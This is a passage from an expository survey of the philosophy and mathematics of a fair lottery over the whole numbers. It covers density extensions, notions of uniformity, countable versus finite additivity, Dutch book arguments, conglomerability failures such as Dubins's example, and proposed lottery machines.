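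A Banach limit also extends density to every set of whole numbers when we apply it to each set's running fractions. It assigns a number to every bounded sequence, and this number equals the ordinary limit where there is one. The value of a sum of two sequences is the sum of their values, a sequence without negative terms never gets a negative value, and deleting the first term does not change the value. These rules determine the values of some sequences that have no ordinary limit. For example, deleting the first term of 0, 1, 0, 1, … gives 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so the two sequences have the same value. They add up to 1, 1, 1, …, so each has the value 1/2.

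Neither method gives a unique answer. If the ultrafilter counts the set 9, 99, 999, … as large, the numbers beginning with 1 have probability 1/9. If it counts 19, 199, 1,999, … as large, they have probability 5/9. Other extensions of density allow a wider range. Sleziak and Ziman (2013) prove in *Range of density measures* that an extension can give a set any value between the greatest density of any set inside it and the least density of any set containing it.

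For the numbers beginning with 1, these bounds are 0 and 1. No number from 2,000 to 9,999 begins with 1, and there is a similar gap between every power of ten and the next. A set with positive density cannot keep having such gaps, because far enough along it must contain roughly that proportion of the numbers in every such stretch. So any subset of the numbers beginning with 1 that has a density has density 0. By the same reasoning, any set that has a density and contains all the numbers beginning with 1 has density 1.

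An extension of density can give a value outside the range from 1/9 to 5/9 by weighting the rooms unequally. Suppose room n has weight n, and we track the set's share of the total weight as we count more rooms. Sleziak and Ziman show that this share converges exactly when the plain fraction does, and to the same number. When the plain fraction does not converge, the weighted share can vary more widely. For the numbers beginning with 1, it oscillates between about 0.03 and about 0.76.

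Wenmackers suggests that the width of the range measures how pathological a set is, and doubts that physicists need to care about pathological sets. By this standard the numbers beginning with 1 are as pathological as a set can be, yet an occupant could find out whether their own number is one of them by stepping outside and reading its first digit. De Finetti would not mind the range of values, since he took probabilities to express personal opinions, on which two reasonable people may differ. The range is more of a problem for someone who wanted equal ignorance to determine the probability.

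Nobody can write down one of these extensions explicitly, either. In 1995 Kadane and Anthony O'Hagan imagined a computer scientist who wants the probability that a random whole number has some property. Lauwers (2009), in *The uniform distributions puzzle*, proves that no computer scientist could implement a probability of this kind on all sets. Suppose such a probability gives every number probability 0. Take any infinite set of whole numbers and colour the number line in alternating stretches, black from the first member of the set up to the second, white from the second up to the third, and so on. Deleting the first member swaps the colours of all but finitely many numbers, and so changes the probability of black from p to 1 − p. With a little extra work for the case where p is 1/2, this sorts the infinite sets into two kinds, according to whether black has a probability above 1/2, and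 every infinite set contains infinite sets of both kinds. Proving in set theory that such a sorting exists requires a strong form of the axiom of choice.

### Three notions of uniformity

Agreement with density is not the only way to spell out "uniform" on the whole numbers. Schirokauer and Kadane (2007), in *Uniform Distributions on the Natural Numbers*, compare three conditions on a finitely additive probability defined for every set:

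- Limiting frequency: every set with a natural density has that density as its probability.
- Shift invariance: moving every member of a set along by one room does not change its probability.
- Remainder classes: for every m, the numbers that leave a given remainder on division by m have probability 1/m.

Any probability that satisfies limiting frequency is shift-invariant, and any shift-invariant probability satisfies the remainder condition. The second implication holds because shifts carry the m remainder classes onto one another, so all m have the same probability, which must be 1/m because the probabilities add up to 1.

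The first implication needs more care, because a set without a density might change its probability when shifted. We split the set into its odd and even members and let G be either part. No two members of G are neighbours, so G does not overlap the set G′ formed by moving each member down one room. Let H be the set of odd rooms that belong to neither G nor G′. Together, G and H contain exactly one room from each of the pairs 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, so their union has density 1/2. The union of G′ and H also has density 1/2, since the shift changes the count among the first n rooms by at most one. Both unions therefore have probability 1/2, and we subtract the probability of H from each to find that G and G′ have the same probability.

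Neither implication holds in reverse. Take the set made up of one room starting at 1, two starting at 4, three starting at 9, and in general n rooms starting at n². This set has density 1/2, but a shift-invariant probability can give it any value from 0 to 1. For example, we can get 1 by replacing the first n rooms in the definition of density with the n rooms starting at n². Shifting a set by one room changes the count in each such window by at most one, so the limit is shift-invariant. Every window lies inside our set, so the set has probability 1.

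For the other case, suppose we remove single rooms from the corridor at spacings that slowly grow, first three apart, then four, then five, and so on. A shift-invariant probability must give the removed rooms probability 0. For any k, they are eventually at least k apart, so from that point k shifted copies do not overlap, and each copy has probability at most 1/k. The remainder condition allows the removed rooms any probability up to 1, because they include infinitely many members of every remainder class.

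Schirokauer and Kadane decline to name one notion as correct. Shift invariance is the most clearly motivated in the corridor case, since nobody inside would notice if everyone moved one door along. Limiting frequency gives sharper answers, but it gives more weight to windows that start at room 1, and the occupants' ignorance does not justify that.

### The probability that two random integers are coprime

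Two whole numbers are coprime if they have no common factor greater than 1. The fraction of pairs of numbers up to n that are coprime tends to 6/π², about 0.608, as n grows. Number theory books often restate this as the probability that two random integers are coprime. In *On the probability that two random integers are coprime*, Lei and Kadane (2018) ask what that probability is when each notion of uniformity is extended to pairs.

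Limiting frequency gives a probability of exactly 6/π² that two whole numbers share no prime factor. Under either of the weaker notions, this probability can take any value from 0 to 6/π². The remainder condition is enough to fix the upper limit. For each prime p, both numbers are multiples of p with probability 1/p², so the probability that they share no prime on a finite list is the product of 1 − 1/p² over the primes on that list. As the list grows, this product falls towards 6/π².

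The lower limit is 0 because the grid of pairs contains arbitrarily large squares with no coprime pair in them. For example, 14 and 15 each share a factor with both 20 and 21, which gives a two-by-two square. Lei and Kadane use the Chinese remainder theorem to show that such squares exist at every size. The theorem guarantees that some number has any chosen remainders on division by different primes. A shift-invariant probability can concentrate on larger and larger squares of this kind, and it then gives coprime pairs probability 0.

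Lei and Kadane also propose a countably additive probability that yields 6/π². It covers only sets defined by which primes divide a number, gives the multiples of each prime p probability 1/p, and treats divisibility by different primes as independent. No such probability exists on the whole numbers. The numbers whose prime factors are exactly a given finite set would have probability 0, since the product of 1 − 1/p over all the other primes is 0. Every whole number has a finite set of prime factors, and there are only countably many such sets, so countable additivity would give the whole numbers total probability 0, not 1.

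### Weak thinnability

Kerkvliet and Meester looked for a condition stronger than limiting frequency that would fix the probabilities of more sets. They started from the fact that an ordinary uniform distribution is still uniform over a part of its range once we learn that the outcome lies in that part.

To carry this over to the corridor, take a set C that has a density and number its members afresh as 1, 2, 3 and so on, in order. For any set A, the thinned set C∘A consists of the members of C whose new numbers belong to A. If C and A are both the even numbers, C∘A is the multiples of 4. Weak thinnability requires that

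P(C∘A) = P(C) × P(A).

It also includes two technical conditions. The first is that if A has at least as many members as B among the first n rooms, for every n, then A is at least as probable as B. The second is that the rooms beyond any given point together have probability 1. These conditions imply agreement with density. They also imply that the probability of any set lies within the long-run range of its running fraction, so the numbers beginning with 1 must have a probability between 1/9 and 5/9.

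The product rule narrows the range further. Suppose we divide almost all of the corridor into three non-overlapping sets with densities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and spread a copy of A over each by thinning. The combined set A′ has probability (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4) × P(A) = P(A). A′ mixes a copy of A stretched by a factor of 2 with copies stretched by a factor of 4, so the highs of one partly cancel the lows of another, and the running fraction of A′ usually swings less than that of A. Mixing in copies at more and more scales can shrink the swings to zero, which leaves only one possible value for P(A).

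When this works, the value is the logarithmic density of A, in which room n has weight 1/n. This is the limit, as D grows, of the total weight of A's members up to room D, divided by ln D. If A is the set of numbers beginning with 1, its rooms from 1,000 to 1,999 have a total weight of about ln 2, while all the rooms from 1,000 to 9,999 have about ln 10. The same ratio recurs at every power of ten, so the probability is ln 2/ln 10, or about 0.301. *Averaging along Uniform Random Integers* (2011) gets the same figure using a different but equivalent density. Benford's law also gives this figure for how often 1 is the leading digit in everyday data.

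All weakly thinnable probabilities assign a set the same value exactly when the weighted average over the rooms from x to Dx approaches one number as D grows, at a rate that does not depend on the starting point x. They disagree about Wenmackers's set because its stretches keep lengthening even on a logarithmic scale.

| Set of rooms | Limiting frequency | Shift invariance | Remainder classes | Weak thinnability |
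|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Squares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All but single rooms at growing spacings | 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| n rooms starting at each n² | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Numbers beginning with 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.301 |
| Wenmackers's set | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | no single value |

The family of sets is not an algebra, and Kerkvliet and Meester see no need for it to be one, because additivity concerns only non-overlapping sets. They prove that no finite collection of bets at these probabilities guarantees a loss. This needs proof because finite additivity rules out such a loss on an algebra but not on every family of sets.

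It is harder to justify applying the product rule only when C has a density. Kerkvliet and Meester show that the unrestricted rule fails on their family. If A consists of the intervals [1, 2), [4, 8), [16, 32) and so on, then A and its complement both have probability 1/2. The unrestricted rule would give A thinned by its complement a probability of 1/4, but the result is about 0.257. They chose the weaker rule because it determines the probabilities of many sets. That is a sensible aim for a mathematical theory, but it gives an occupant of the corridor no independent reason to accept 0.301.

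### What an occupant can say

Under any of the three notions, your room number is even with probability 1/2, ends in 7 with probability 1/10, and is a square with probability 0. You must also be certain that it is above a trillion, and above any other number someone names, while remaining certain that it is finite. Whatever number you then find on your door, you were certain beforehand that it would be larger. The dispute over conglomerability is partly about whether rational beliefs can have this feature. Conglomerability is the requirement that an event's overall probability lie within the range of its probabilities given each cell of a partition.

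You cannot say that you are likelier to be in one of the first thousand rooms than in room 7, since both have probability 0. As with two points of an interval, the probability that you are in room 7, given that you are in room 7 or room 8, is undefined, so a value of 1/2 has to be assumed separately. Limiting frequency alone is also consistent with any probability from 0 to 1 that your room number begins with 1.

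The answers the theory does give depend on how the rooms are numbered. If the same people swapped room numbers, the probability of belonging to a particular infinite group of them could change, but the probability of being any one person would still be 0.

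## Must rational probabilities be countably additive?

If you give every room in the corridor probability 0, you break only one of Kolmogorov's axioms, countable additivity, which he defended as a convenience. Showing that your beliefs are irrational takes a further argument. Most of the arguments concern either the bets you would accept or how your beliefs would change once you learned your room number.

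### De Finetti's case

De Finetti saw nothing irrational in treating all whole numbers alike. Howson reports his point that everyone allows a uniform distribution over finitely many outcomes and over a bounded interval. De Finetti thought it should be allowed over a countably infinite set too, but countable additivity rules this out. If the probabilities of rooms 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to 1, some finite set of rooms has a total above 0.99, and the infinitely many other rooms share less than 0.01. You have no evidence for such a bias, and the axiom doesn't specify which rooms to favour. De Finetti found it strange that a formal axiom should impose opinions of this kind "instead of being neutral". He claimed only that you may treat the rooms alike, not that you must, and he was content to assume countable additivity in problems where it was useful.

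He also thought the axiom's limit was arbitrary. If probabilities had to add up over every infinite collection, a uniform distribution on an interval would be impossible, so defenders of countable additivity require this only for countable collections. Kerkvliet (2015), in *The supertask of an infinite lottery*, sharpens the objection. Length gives some sets a positive probability although every point in them has probability 0, and those sets have as many points as the whole interval. Kerkvliet thinks the same should be possible in a countable space, but countable additivity rules it out. Pruss (2012) once reasoned similarly, seeing intuitive grounds for unrestricted additivity and for finite additivity but none for anything in between. Pruss later judged this a mistake, made without knowing what happens to conglomerability when countable additivity fails.

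Leonard Savage, whose theory of rational choice is the basis of much later decision theory, also left out countable additivity. He wanted to assign a probability to every set of possibilities, which is hard to combine with countable additivity for the reasons Banach and Kuratowski found. Liu (2020) judges Savage's reason inconclusive in *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism*.

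### Bets on every room

Suppose your probability for a claim is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true. A Dutch book is a collection of bets, each at a price you accept, that together lose you money whatever happens. If you give each room probability 0, you will sell a bet on each room for nothing. Once you have sold them all, you must pay 1 on the bet for the room you are in. More generally, if your probabilities for the rooms add up to s, where s is below 1, you collect s and pay out 1.

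In 1999 Jon Williamson developed this into a general argument, which Easwaran reconstructs in *Why Countable Additivity?*. The argument applies to any partition, meaning any division of the possibilities into non-overlapping cases that cover them all. Your opponent chooses a stake for each case, positive if you are to buy the bet and negative if you are to sell it, but only a finite amount of money may change hands in the buying and selling. You are then safe from a Dutch book exactly when your probabilities for the cases are never negative and add up to 1.

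Without the condition about money, even someone who obeys countable additivity can face a Dutch book. Vann McGee showed in 1999 that there is one against anyone who gives infinitely many cases a positive probability. For example, suppose you give room n probability 1/2ⁿ. For every n, your opponent offers a bet on which you win 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 if you are in room n + 1 and lose 2ⁿ − 1 if you are in room n. Each bet is fair by your probabilities, but together they lose you 1 whichever room you are in. In room 1, you lose 1 on the first bet. In room 2, you win 2 on the first bet and lose 3 on the second, and in room 3, you win 6 on the second and lose 7 on the third.

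Williamson's argument also proves too much. It applies to partitions of any size, so it rules out even the uniform distribution on an interval, under which you would sell a bet on every point for nothing. Easwaran repairs the argument by adopting Brian Skyrms's suggestion that people need accept only bets whose price is strictly in their favour. This is a sensible limit, since anyone who sells a bet for nothing can lose but cannot gain. You still face a sure loss in the corridor, because you can charge 1/3 for the bet on room 1, 1/9 for the bet on room 2, 1/27 for the bet on room 3, and so on. You regard every sale as a gain, but you collect 1/2 in total and pay out 1. The same loss can't arise on an interval, because each of the uncountably many bets would have to bring you some positive amount, and uncountably many positive amounts have an infinite total. The repaired argument therefore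 supports countable additivity but no stronger form of additivity.

De Finetti knew that his lottery was open to a Dutch book. He replied, as Howson explains, that the Dutch book argument assumes that a package of fair bets is itself fair. This is strictly false even for small packages, because people dislike risk. De Finetti accepted it as an approximation in the betting arguments for the finite rules, which never need more than three small bets, but he thought that extending it to infinitely many bets would assume the point at issue. He therefore called probabilities coherent when no finite selection of bets guarantees a loss. Your probabilities for the corridor are coherent by that standard, since any finite selection of rooms leaves out infinitely many others.

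Howson doubts that the infinite Dutch book is much more questionable than the finite ones on which many philosophers rely. But McGee's result supports de Finetti. Everyone has to limit the packages of bets that matter, either to a finite number of bets or to a finite sum of money, and only the second limit yields countable additivity. The idea of a fair price gives no reason to prefer the second limit. Arguments for the axioms from rational preference, like Savage's, and from the accuracy of beliefs don't help either, since, as Howson notes, both need an extra assumption of continuity to get beyond finite additivity.

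In a 2008 article, Howson explained de Finetti's attitude by reading coherence as a form of logical consistency. On this reading, a sure loss is only a sign that someone's opinions conflict, as contradictory statements do. Rules of consistency should then leave open any question on which consistent people can disagree, and whether to treat the rooms alike looks like such a question.

In *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, Bartha (2004) accepts the infinite Dutch book argument but denies that you have a fair price for a bet on a single room. You have only relative betting quotients, which specify how you would trade one bet against another. For rooms 7 and 8 the quotient is 1, which means you would think it fair to win some amount if you are in room 7 and lose the same amount if you are in room 8, with no money changing hands otherwise. The two rooms are then equally likely,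 although neither has a probability. These quotients obey counterparts of the finite rules of probability, but countable additivity does not apply to them, because infinitely many quotients of 1 need not have a sum. Unlike de Finetti's zero probabilities, the quotients also determine whether you are more likely to be in one room than another.

But Bartha also allows you to treat shifts of the corridor as symmetries, which gives you an ordinary fair price of 1/2 for "my room is even". By the same reasoning, your fair price is one in a million for "my number leaves remainder 7 on division by a million". A bet on room 7 alone pays out only if the remainder bet does, so you should be glad to sell the room 7 bet for anything over a millionth. Repeating the argument with larger divisors shows that you should be glad to sell a bet on any single room at any positive price, which is all that Skyrms's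 version of the Dutch book requires. To escape it, Bartha would have to reject infinite packages of bets, as de Finetti did, and someone who rejects them can give each room probability 0 from the start.

### Dubins's example

The probabilist Lester Dubins put a harder case to de Finetti. Someone tosses a fair coin. On heads they draw a whole number uniformly, so each number has probability 0. On tails they draw each number n with probability 1/2ⁿ. They show you the number but not the coin.

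Suppose the number is 12. The probability of heads and 12 is 1/2 × 0 = 0, and the probability of tails and 12 is 1/2 × 1/4,096 = 1/8,192. Given 12, the probability of tails is therefore 1. Every other number gives the same result. Before the draw, you give heads probability 1/2, but you know that you will give it probability 0 once you see the number.

Conglomerability fails here because the probability of heads is 0 given each possible number but 1/2 overall. This failure can cost you money. Before the draw, you pay 0.50 for a bet that returns 1 on heads. After the draw, you think the bet is worthless and sell it back for 0.01, losing 0.49. De Finetti could object that the scheme must allow for infinitely many possible numbers, but you never make more than two trades.

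De Finetti answered that such surprises appear whenever we pass from the finite to the infinite, and that people call them paradoxical "only until we become accustomed to them". He also recommended betting by a cut-off, for example on tails if the number is 10 or less and on heads if it is larger. You then lose only if the coin lands tails and the number exceeds 10, which has probability 1/2,048. A higher cut-off is always better, so there is no best one. If you follow the conditional probabilities and bet on tails whatever the number, you lose half the time.

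Howson agrees that this betting strategy is sound but thinks it hides an inconsistency, because your probability for heads now conflicts with the probability you know you will have. One could avoid the inconsistency by giving up conditionalisation, the rule that when you learn something, your new probabilities should be your earlier probabilities conditional on it. Howson did this in *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* (2014), which rejects conditionalisation as a general rule where only finite additivity holds. In his last, posthumous paper, he calls this a strategy of despair. Conditionalisation is how people learn from experience according to the Bayesian theory that he and de Finetti shared, and he preferred to give up the lottery.

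Two players can reach conflicting certainties even when neither draw is biased. Ann and Bea each draw a whole number uniformly and independently, and the larger number wins. Ann sees that hers is 12. Bea's number exceeds 12 with probability 1, so Ann is certain she has lost. Bea sees that hers is 3,000,000 and is equally certain she has lost. Both would pay to exchange numbers, and each can know that the other would too.

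If we partition the outcomes by Ann's number, the probability that Bea's number is larger is 1 in every cell, but if we partition them by Bea's number, it is 0 in every cell. No overall probability can agree with both partitions, and the value that symmetry suggests, 1/2, agrees with neither.

### How far the failure extends

Countably additive probabilities never behave like this over a countable partition. If the cells C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on all have positive probability, then

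P(E) = P(E | C₁)P(C₁) + P(E | C₂)P(C₂) + …

The weights P(C₁), P(C₂) and so on add up to 1, so P(E) is an average of the conditional probabilities and lies within their range. In Dubins's example the weights are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only 1/2. The formula would give tails a probability of 1/2, although tails is certain in every cell.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's *The extent of non-conglomerability of finitely additive probabilities* (1984) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, every probability that takes infinitely many values and is finitely but not countably additive fails to be conglomerable in some countable partition. Any finitely additive probability is a unique mixture of a countably additive part and a "purely" finitely additive part, which has no countably additive component. The paper also shows that the second part's share of the mixture is an upper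 bound on the gap between an event's overall probability and the range of its conditional probabilities. In Dubins's example, the uniform draw makes up half the mixture, so the bound is 1/2, and the gap is also 1/2.

If you accept only finite additivity, you cannot avoid such cases by choosing the lottery carefully. But someone who insists on conglomerability must say which partitions it covers, because uncountable ones cause problems even for countably additive probabilities. Suppose you choose a point on a globe so that equal areas are equally likely. The point has a probability of about 0.71 of lying within 45 degrees of the equator, because about 71 per cent of the surface does. The great circles through both poles divide up the globe. If you learn which circle your point is on and treat equal lengths of it as equally likely, the probability is only 1/2, because half of each circle lies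 within 45 degrees of the equator. Standard theory restores agreement by giving more weight to the parts of each circle near the equator. But then the distribution on the same circle is uniform when we treat it as the equator and uneven when we treat it as a line of longitude.

De Finetti cited a version of this puzzle, known as Borel's paradox, to show that conglomerability can also fail outside his lottery. The comparison is only partly fair. In the globe case, one can attribute the failure to the meaning of "given that the point is on this circle", since the circle has probability 0. In Dubins's example, every number has a positive probability, so the conditional probabilities follow from the ordinary ratio formula.

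### Easwaran's argument

Easwaran defends requiring additivity for countable sums but not larger ones, and his argument does not appeal to bets. It relies on his Comparative Principle, the principle that one probability function cannot give every cell of a partition a higher probability than another does. If two single-winner lotteries have the same tickets, it would be absurd for every ticket-holder to have a better chance in the second, since a change that raises some tickets' chances must lower others'.

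The uniform lottery violates this principle when we compare it with one that gives number n probability 1/2ⁿ. Every number has a positive probability in the second lottery and probability 0 in the uniform one. Any probability whose values on a countable partition add up to less than 1 violates the principle in the same way. If the values fall short of 1 by ε, we can add ε/2 to the first, ε/4 to the second, ε/8 to the third, and so on. The new values add up to 1, and each is larger than the one it replaces.

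Nobody can do this with an uncountable partition, because uncountably many increases would have an infinite total. The construction therefore doesn't rule out the uniform distribution on an interval, and the argument doesn't extend to uncountable sums. When a point has probability 0 on both distributions being compared, Easwaran turns to density, but doesn't assume that density always determines which is likelier.

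De Finetti's defenders can reply that the probabilities of single numbers don't fix the probabilities of infinite sets. The set of numbers above 1,000, for example, has probability 1 in the uniform lottery and 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ in the other. Easwaran answers that this makes matters worse, since the set is less likely in the second lottery even though every number in it is more likely there. *Conglomerability, disintegrability and the comparative principle* proves that the Comparative Principle is strictly stronger than conglomerability. This is a reason to expect deadlock, because someone who already accepts the failure of conglomerability in Dubins's example has little reason to accept a stronger principle.

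Easwaran answers the charge that stopping at countable sums is arbitrary. Anyone who finds the principle compelling has a reason to go beyond finite additivity but none to go beyond countable additivity.

### A weaker rule that still bans the lottery

Howson looked for the weakest assumption that, added to finite additivity, rules out Dubins's example. He started from the idea that if premises are certain, so is any conclusion that follows from them. In elementary logic, any conclusion that follows from infinitely many premises already follows from finitely many of them, so finite additivity guarantees that if the premises all have probability 1, the conclusion does too. But this guarantee does not extend to statements that combine infinitely many others, such as the strong law of large numbers, and much of probability theory concerns such statements.

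Howson restores it with a rule he calls C-minus: if each of countably many propositions has probability 1, so does their conjunction. This rules out the lottery, because "number 1 does not win", "number 2 does not win" and so on each have probability 1, so it would also have probability 1 that no number wins. C-minus also rules out Dubins's probabilities. For every n, "if n appears, the coin landed tails" has probability 1, so the conjunction of these statements would too. Since some number must appear, tails would then have probability 1, which contradicts the assumption that the coin is fair.

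C-minus is weaker than countable additivity, as you can see by mixing the two draws. Suppose you give half your belief to a uniform draw and half to a draw with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and consider only which number appears. Number n has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. These probabilities add up to only 1/2, so countable additivity fails. But C-minus holds, because every number has a positive probability and the only set with probability 1 is the set of all the numbers.

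The following example exposes a gap in Howson's remedy. Suppose we replace Dubins's uniform draw with a mechanism that draws uniformly 99 times in 100 and otherwise gives n probability 1/2ⁿ. Every combination of coin and number now has a positive probability, so C-minus holds. Each number is a hundredth as likely on heads as on tails, so whichever number appears, your probability for heads falls from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent, and you know this in advance. Howson objected to Dubins's probabilities because you can foresee losing your belief in heads, and his objection applies almost as strongly here. Ruling out this case requires more than C-minus, and full countable additivity is enough.

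The rule also faces de Finetti's question about where to stop. On an interval, each statement "the point is not x" has probability 1, but the conjunction of all these statements is false. Howson replies that nobody measures a real number exactly. Measurement only places a quantity in some interval, and a line can be divided into at most countably many intervals. That may be right about measurement, but it helps less if the question is who you are, since you are exactly one person however many people there are.

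Howson left it open whether to adopt countable additivity. He thought failures of conglomerability are not by themselves an argument for it, since mathematics has often accepted odd consequences for the sake of a fruitful theory.

### Learning from experience

Another defence of countable additivity appeals to its role in learning from evidence. Suppose you give probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that every observation in an endless series will be a 1, and spread the other half over the rival hypotheses that the first 0 will come at the first observation, the second, the third, and so on. If the rivals have probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, then after ten 1s the surviving rivals are those that started with a total of 1/2,048, and your probability for the hypothesis has risen to about 0.999. Without countable additivity, every rival could have probability 0 while together they have probability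 1/2. A finite run of 1s would then rule out only finitely many rivals, whose total probability is 0, so your probability for the hypothesis would stay at 1/2 however long the run.

The philosopher Kevin Kelly objects that countable additivity thereby assumes what a sceptic doubts, namely that a false generalisation will probably fail early. Bartha answers that there is no good reason to treat the rivals equally in this case, because they are not symmetrical. "The first 0 comes at observation 1,000" implies that none of the previous 999 observations was a 0. You also don't know that a 0 will ever come. In the corridor, by contrast, you know that exactly one room is yours, and being in room 1,000 implies nothing about the earlier rooms except that you are not in them. Bartha thinks this confines the exception to cases like the lottery and leaves countable additivity safe in the testing of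 scientific hypotheses.

Theorems of Bayesian convergence generalise the example with the 1s. They say that with probability 1, a person who keeps conditionalising on new observations will come to give true hypotheses probabilities near 1 and false ones probabilities near 0. The usual proofs assume countable additivity. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, published in September, examine what survives without it. They distinguish two kinds of convergence:

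- Almost-sure convergence: outside some event of probability 0, the probability of each hypothesis approaches 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
- Almost-uniform convergence: for every positive number, however small, there is an exceptional event less probable than that number, and outside this event the approach happens at a common rate.

With countable additivity, almost-sure convergence implies almost-uniform convergence. Without it, almost-sure convergence can hold while almost-uniform convergence fails, as in the corridor example. Suppose an attendant calls out the room numbers in order, and at each call you learn whether the number is yours. You are sure to find out eventually whether your room number is even. But for any number of calls fixed in advance, the probability is 1 that your number will not be among them, so you will still have learned nothing useful about whether it is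 even.

A 2021 paper by Michael Nielsen claimed that almost-uniform convergence holds exactly when two conditions are met. The first is that every event is close, in probability, to an event you can settle with finitely many observations. The second is countable additivity over the possible times at which your probability for a hypothesis first rises above a given threshold. The attendant's calls violate the second condition. Your probability for "my room is even" stays at 1/2 until your number is called. The chance that it first passes 0.9 at any particular call is 0, but the chance that it does so at some call is 1/2.

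Khan and colleagues prove that the two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Their counterexample mixes a countably additive probability with a finitely additive one that takes only the values 0 and 1. You can reach any given level of accuracy at a common rate outside some small exceptional event, but no single small event works for every level. With countable additivity, you could choose exceptional events with probabilities of at most, say, 1/1,000, 1/2,000, 1/4,000 and so on, and their union would still be small. With finite additivity alone, their union need not be small.

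The paper also shows that giving up countable additivity need not destroy the guarantees. Changing one sequence of numbers in the counterexample restores almost-uniform convergence, although the resulting probability is still only finitely additive. Almost-sure convergence for every event also holds for some probabilities that are not countably additive. Someone who wants assurance of learning from experience therefore has to choose probabilities with some care, but does not need the axiom. As Howson says, citing the convergence of opinions as evidence for countable additivity would also beg the question.

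### Whether anyone could build the lottery

Some philosophers dismiss the infinite fair lottery because no process could carry it out. Norton (2018), in *How NOT to Build an Infinite Lottery Machine*, explains why designs for one fail. The simplest uses a pointer spun on a dial, with the rational fractions of a full turn numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the pointer stops at one of these fractions, we read off its number. But the probability that it stops at one of them is 0, so the machine almost never gives a result.

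We could make every spin count by dividing the whole dial into Vitali's sets and numbering those instead. But nobody can say which angles belong to which set, so nobody can read the result. Norton argues that every machine made from ordinary random devices faces the same dilemma. If we can read its outcomes, they have probabilities, which must all be 0, so the machine works with probability 0. A machine that works with positive probability must therefore have non-measurable outcome sets, which we cannot read. Replacing countable additivity with finite additivity lets us assign probabilities to these sets but does not help us identify them.

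A design by Pruss shows the dilemma in another form. Every occupant of the corridor spins a pointer, and the one with the smallest result wins. This treats everyone alike, but with probability 1 there is no smallest result, because some of the infinitely many spinners will get below any positive number. Pruss therefore compares the results by a well-ordering, an arrangement of the real numbers in which every non-empty collection has a first member. A unique winner then exists with probability 1, but nobody can name that winner, because the axiom of choice implies that a well-ordering exists without specifying one.

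Norton's conclusion depends on the presumption that no one can explicitly define a non-measurable set. Solovay's theorem makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. If we add an axiom Kurt Gödel studied, which says that every set arises by a definite construction, then a formula does define a well-ordering of the real numbers, and hence a non-measurable set. Few set theorists accept that axiom, and even then the formula would not give anyone a practical way to read the machine.

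Casper Storm Hansen proposed a different kind of lottery, in which infinitely many gods remove balls from an urn. In the version that Kerkvliet analyses, god k acts 1/k of a minute after noon, finds k + 1 balls and removes one at random. There is no first god to act, but god 1 acts last and leaves a single ball. If a given ball is still there when god k arrives, it survives to the end with probability

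k/(k + 1) × (k − 1)/k × … × 1/2 = 1/(k + 1).

This holds for every k, so each ball has probability 0 of being the last. However, Kerkvliet proves that the rules allow the final ball to have any probability from 0 to 1 of being even. The rules specify what each god does with the balls in the urn, but not which balls those are. As we look back towards noon, the proportion of even balls in the urn can tend to any value from 0 to 1. Even if the gods could carry out their task, their lottery would give each number the same chance but might almost always produce an odd one.

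Norton does accept one machine. In quantum mechanics, a particle with an exact momentum has a wave spread evenly over all of space. If we divide a line into numbered intervals of equal length and observe where the particle appears, every interval has the same chance. But the wave cannot be normalised because its total is infinite, so Norton concludes that these chances are not probabilities. One may also doubt that the machine is physically possible, because physicists usually treat an exact momentum as an idealisation of waves that are wide but finite.

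### The corridor without a machine

None of this counts against equal probabilities in the corridor, where nobody draws anything. Bartha points out that even when there is a draw, your probabilities need not match the chances of the device. Suppose you pick blindly between two coins, one with a 90 per cent chance of landing heads and the other with a 90 per cent chance of landing tails. You should give heads probability 1/2, although you know the coin in your hand is unfair.

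The corridor even offers some support for de Finetti that a single draw does not. Suppose all the occupants give room n probability 1/2ⁿ, as countable additivity permits. Each is then more than 99.9 per cent sure of being in one of the first ten rooms and would bet heavily on it, but only ten would win and infinitely many would lose. If they instead all give every room probability 0 and bet that their room number is above ten, only ten lose. The same holds for any other finite bound. The occupants who treat the rooms alike do badly only if they make infinitely many bets.

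But the trouble with conglomerability remains even without a machine. Suppose the occupants live forever, their days are numbered from 1, and you have forgotten both the date and your room number. Center Indifference gives equal probability to every combination of room and day. If you look at your door first and see 12, you must treat all the days alike, so you become certain that the day number is larger than 12. If you look at the calendar first and see 12, you become certain that your room number is larger than 12. Whichever you look at first, you will conclude that the other number is larger, as Ann and Bea do.

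You cannot tell which conclusion is right by counting people. In any given room, the day number is larger than the room number on all but finitely many days, but on any given day, the room number is larger than the day number for all but finitely many occupants.

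## Infinitesimal probabilities

The second way out of the corridor problem is to give each room an infinitesimal probability, which is positive but smaller than 1/n for every whole number n. "I am in room 7", which may be true, then has a higher probability than "I am in no room at all", which cannot be true. If every room had probability 0, the two claims would be equally probable.

### Reserving zero for the impossible

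This response rests on a principle called regularity, which says that only an impossible event has probability zero. According to Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and Non-Archimedean Approaches to Uniform Processes*, its early advocates in the 1950s and 1960s included Rudolf Carnap, John Kemeny and Abner Shimony. David Lewis argued for it in 1980. Regularity would remove an oddity that Wenmackers (2024) describes in *Remote Possibilities in Branching Time Structures*: models that allow an infinitely long future typically give it probability zero, although it could become actual.

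Assigning probability zero to each individual also causes practical problems, which Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018) illustrate in *Infinitesimal Probabilities* with a fair infinite lottery. The ratio formula leaves conditional probabilities undefined when the condition has probability zero, as with rooms 7 and 8. Someone who maximises expected value should not care whether they hold a ticket, however large the prize. And someone who finds that their ticket has won cannot learn this by the usual Bayesian rule, which never raises a probability from zero.

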